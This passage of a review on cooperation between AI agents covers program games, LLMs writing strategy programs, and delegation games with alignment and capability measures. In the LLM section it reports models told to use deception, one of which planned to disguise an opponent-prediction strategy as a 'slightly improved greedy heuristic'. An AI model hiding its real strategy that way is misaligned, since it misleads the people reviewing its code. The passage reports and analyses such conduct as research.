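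In these experiments, neither player can choose to stop responding to the other. At a coupling of 1.5, each player's behaviour depends more on its partner's parameter than on its own. Todorov and colleagues therefore also let players learn how sensitive to be to each parameter, using a small neural network. When the sensitivities started at a ratio of 1.5, the learners reached high total payoffs. When they started at zero, gradient learning did not reliably find cooperation in five runs, even though the network could represent it.

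Learned sensitivities also create a new way to cheat if the partner reads only the parameter. A player could keep its parameter high, so that its partner cooperates, and reverse its own sensitivities so that it defects. Duclaux and colleagues showed that undetectable deviations of this kind prevent cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Todorov and colleagues test for equilibrium only in the simpler version, where the coupling is fixed.

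### Language models that write programs

Language models can take part in program games more directly, by writing the programs. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested how well models understand other players' code. They took 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from a public library and asked models whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against a player that always cooperates. The best model tested, OpenAI's o4-mini, answered correctly 87.6 per cent of the time, and 84.2 per cent after the researchers replaced nearly all the names in the code with meaningless strings. Models did worse on strategies that randomise.

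An error rate of 12 to 16 per cent is well below the 37 per cent that a pair of CliqueBots can tolerate when errors are random, but that limit applies to the error rate on the worst program an opponent might submit. The strategies in the library were not written to fool a language model, so the error rate on a program that was could be higher.

In the main experiment, two copies of the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play each other. Each run had ten stages, and in each stage the programs played ten rounds of a base game. Before writing a new program, each copy received its opponent's previous program and the results so far. The programs could also read each other's current code while they ran. Each copy was instructed to maximise its score, to do so as cooperatively as possible, or to use deception where it helped. Each pairing of instructions had ten runs in each of two games, the Prisoner's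 Dilemma and the Coin Game. In the Coin Game, players move around a grid collecting coins and harm their opponent by taking coins of its colour.

The programs relied most on reading the opponent's code in the first stage, and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they also became simpler, settling on variants of tit-for-tat. Models instructed to deceive did not score much better than their opponents, though some made elaborate attempts. In one Coin Game run, a model planned to predict its opponent's next move and told the programmer to disguise this as a "slightly improved greedy heuristic".

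Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner say that the models converge to approximate program equilibria. Their evidence comes from a simulated population of cooperative, deceptive and score-maximising models, in which types with above-average payoffs become more common. In the Coin Game, the score-maximising type took over the population. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, all-cooperative and all-deceptive populations were both stable.

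The study shows which of three sets of instructions can spread, but it provides little evidence about whether the programs were in equilibrium. An equilibrium test would hold one program fixed, look for the program that earns the most against it, and calculate the gain from switching to that program. The study does not calculate this gain. Even two programs that play plain tit-for-tat for ten rounds are an ε-equilibrium only if ε is at least 0.2 points per round, because either program could earn that much more by defecting in the last round.

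A smaller experiment addressed CliqueBot's main weakness, its failure to cooperate with a separately written version of itself. Two copies of DeepSeek-V3 independently wrote programs that were meant to cooperate with similar programs. Over ten runs of 20 rounds, the programs cooperated in 85.5 per cent of moves, and after mutual cooperation they cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases. But the instructions also suggested cooperating at first and using tit-for-tat if comparing the programs' code was inconclusive. Tit-for-tat alone could have produced much of this cooperation, and the experiment does not separate its effect from that of the code comparison.

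### Agents that act for someone else

Even agents that play an exact equilibrium may serve their users badly if they pursue the wrong goals. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, separate this problem from poor play. In a delegation game, each person, called a principal, has an agent that acts for them. Sourbut and colleagues use four measures:

- Individual alignment is how closely an agent's preferences match its principal's.
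- Individual capability is how close an agent comes to its best response.
- Collective alignment is how similar the agents' preferences are to one another.
- Collective capability is how far the agents overcome the losses that their selfish incentives cause.

Individual capability is 1 − ε, where ε is measured here as a share of the range of payoffs the agent could earn, rather than in points. If an agent could earn between 1 and 5 points against the others' strategies and earns 4, it falls short of its best by 1 point out of a range of 4, so ε is 0.25.

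Their main theorem limits how far the principals' average payoff can fall below the best achievable. The limit is the sum of four terms. The first is proportional to the agents' misalignment with their principals. The second is the difference between the agents' average payoff in the worst exact equilibrium and in the worst ε-equilibrium. The third is the gap between the worst exact equilibrium and the best outcome, minus the part that the agents' collective capability closes. The fourth allows for agents that weight the principals' interests differently than the principals' own payoffs would.

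The first term is proportional to the misalignment, so slightly misaligned agents add only slightly to the limit. The second term can be large however small ε is. For example, suppose two players each choose A, B or C, and A is the best choice whatever the other player does. The only exact equilibrium is for both to choose A, which gives each player 100 points. Against a player who chooses B, A gives 1 point, B gives 0.99 and C gives nothing. If both choose B, each gets 0.99 points, which is short of the best response by only 1 per cent of the range available against B.

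Sourbut and colleagues prove that such games exist for every positive ε. They also show that the loss is limited if every ε-equilibrium is close to an exact one. If no player's strategy is further than Δ from the exact equilibrium, the average loss is at most 2Δ times the average payoff range. With a Δ of 0.01 and payoffs ranging from 0 to 5, the average loss is at most 0.1 points per player.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player that cooperates with probability p falls short of its best response by a share p of the range. Two players who always cooperate therefore have an individual capability of 0, but their collective capability is 1 because they reach the best total payoff. In the program game, a pair of CliqueBots scores 1 on both measures, since each is an exact best response to the other.

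In experiments with small random games, the principals did better as each of the four measures rose, and alignment made more difference than capability. Alignment was also easier to estimate from data. To judge an agent's capability, an observer must know what its best alternative would have earned, and agents that always play the same way may never reveal it. If payoffs are never negative and the data include the agents acting both separately and together, Sourbut and colleagues can estimate upper bounds on their capabilities. An agent's true capability may be lower, because a better alternative may be missing from the data.
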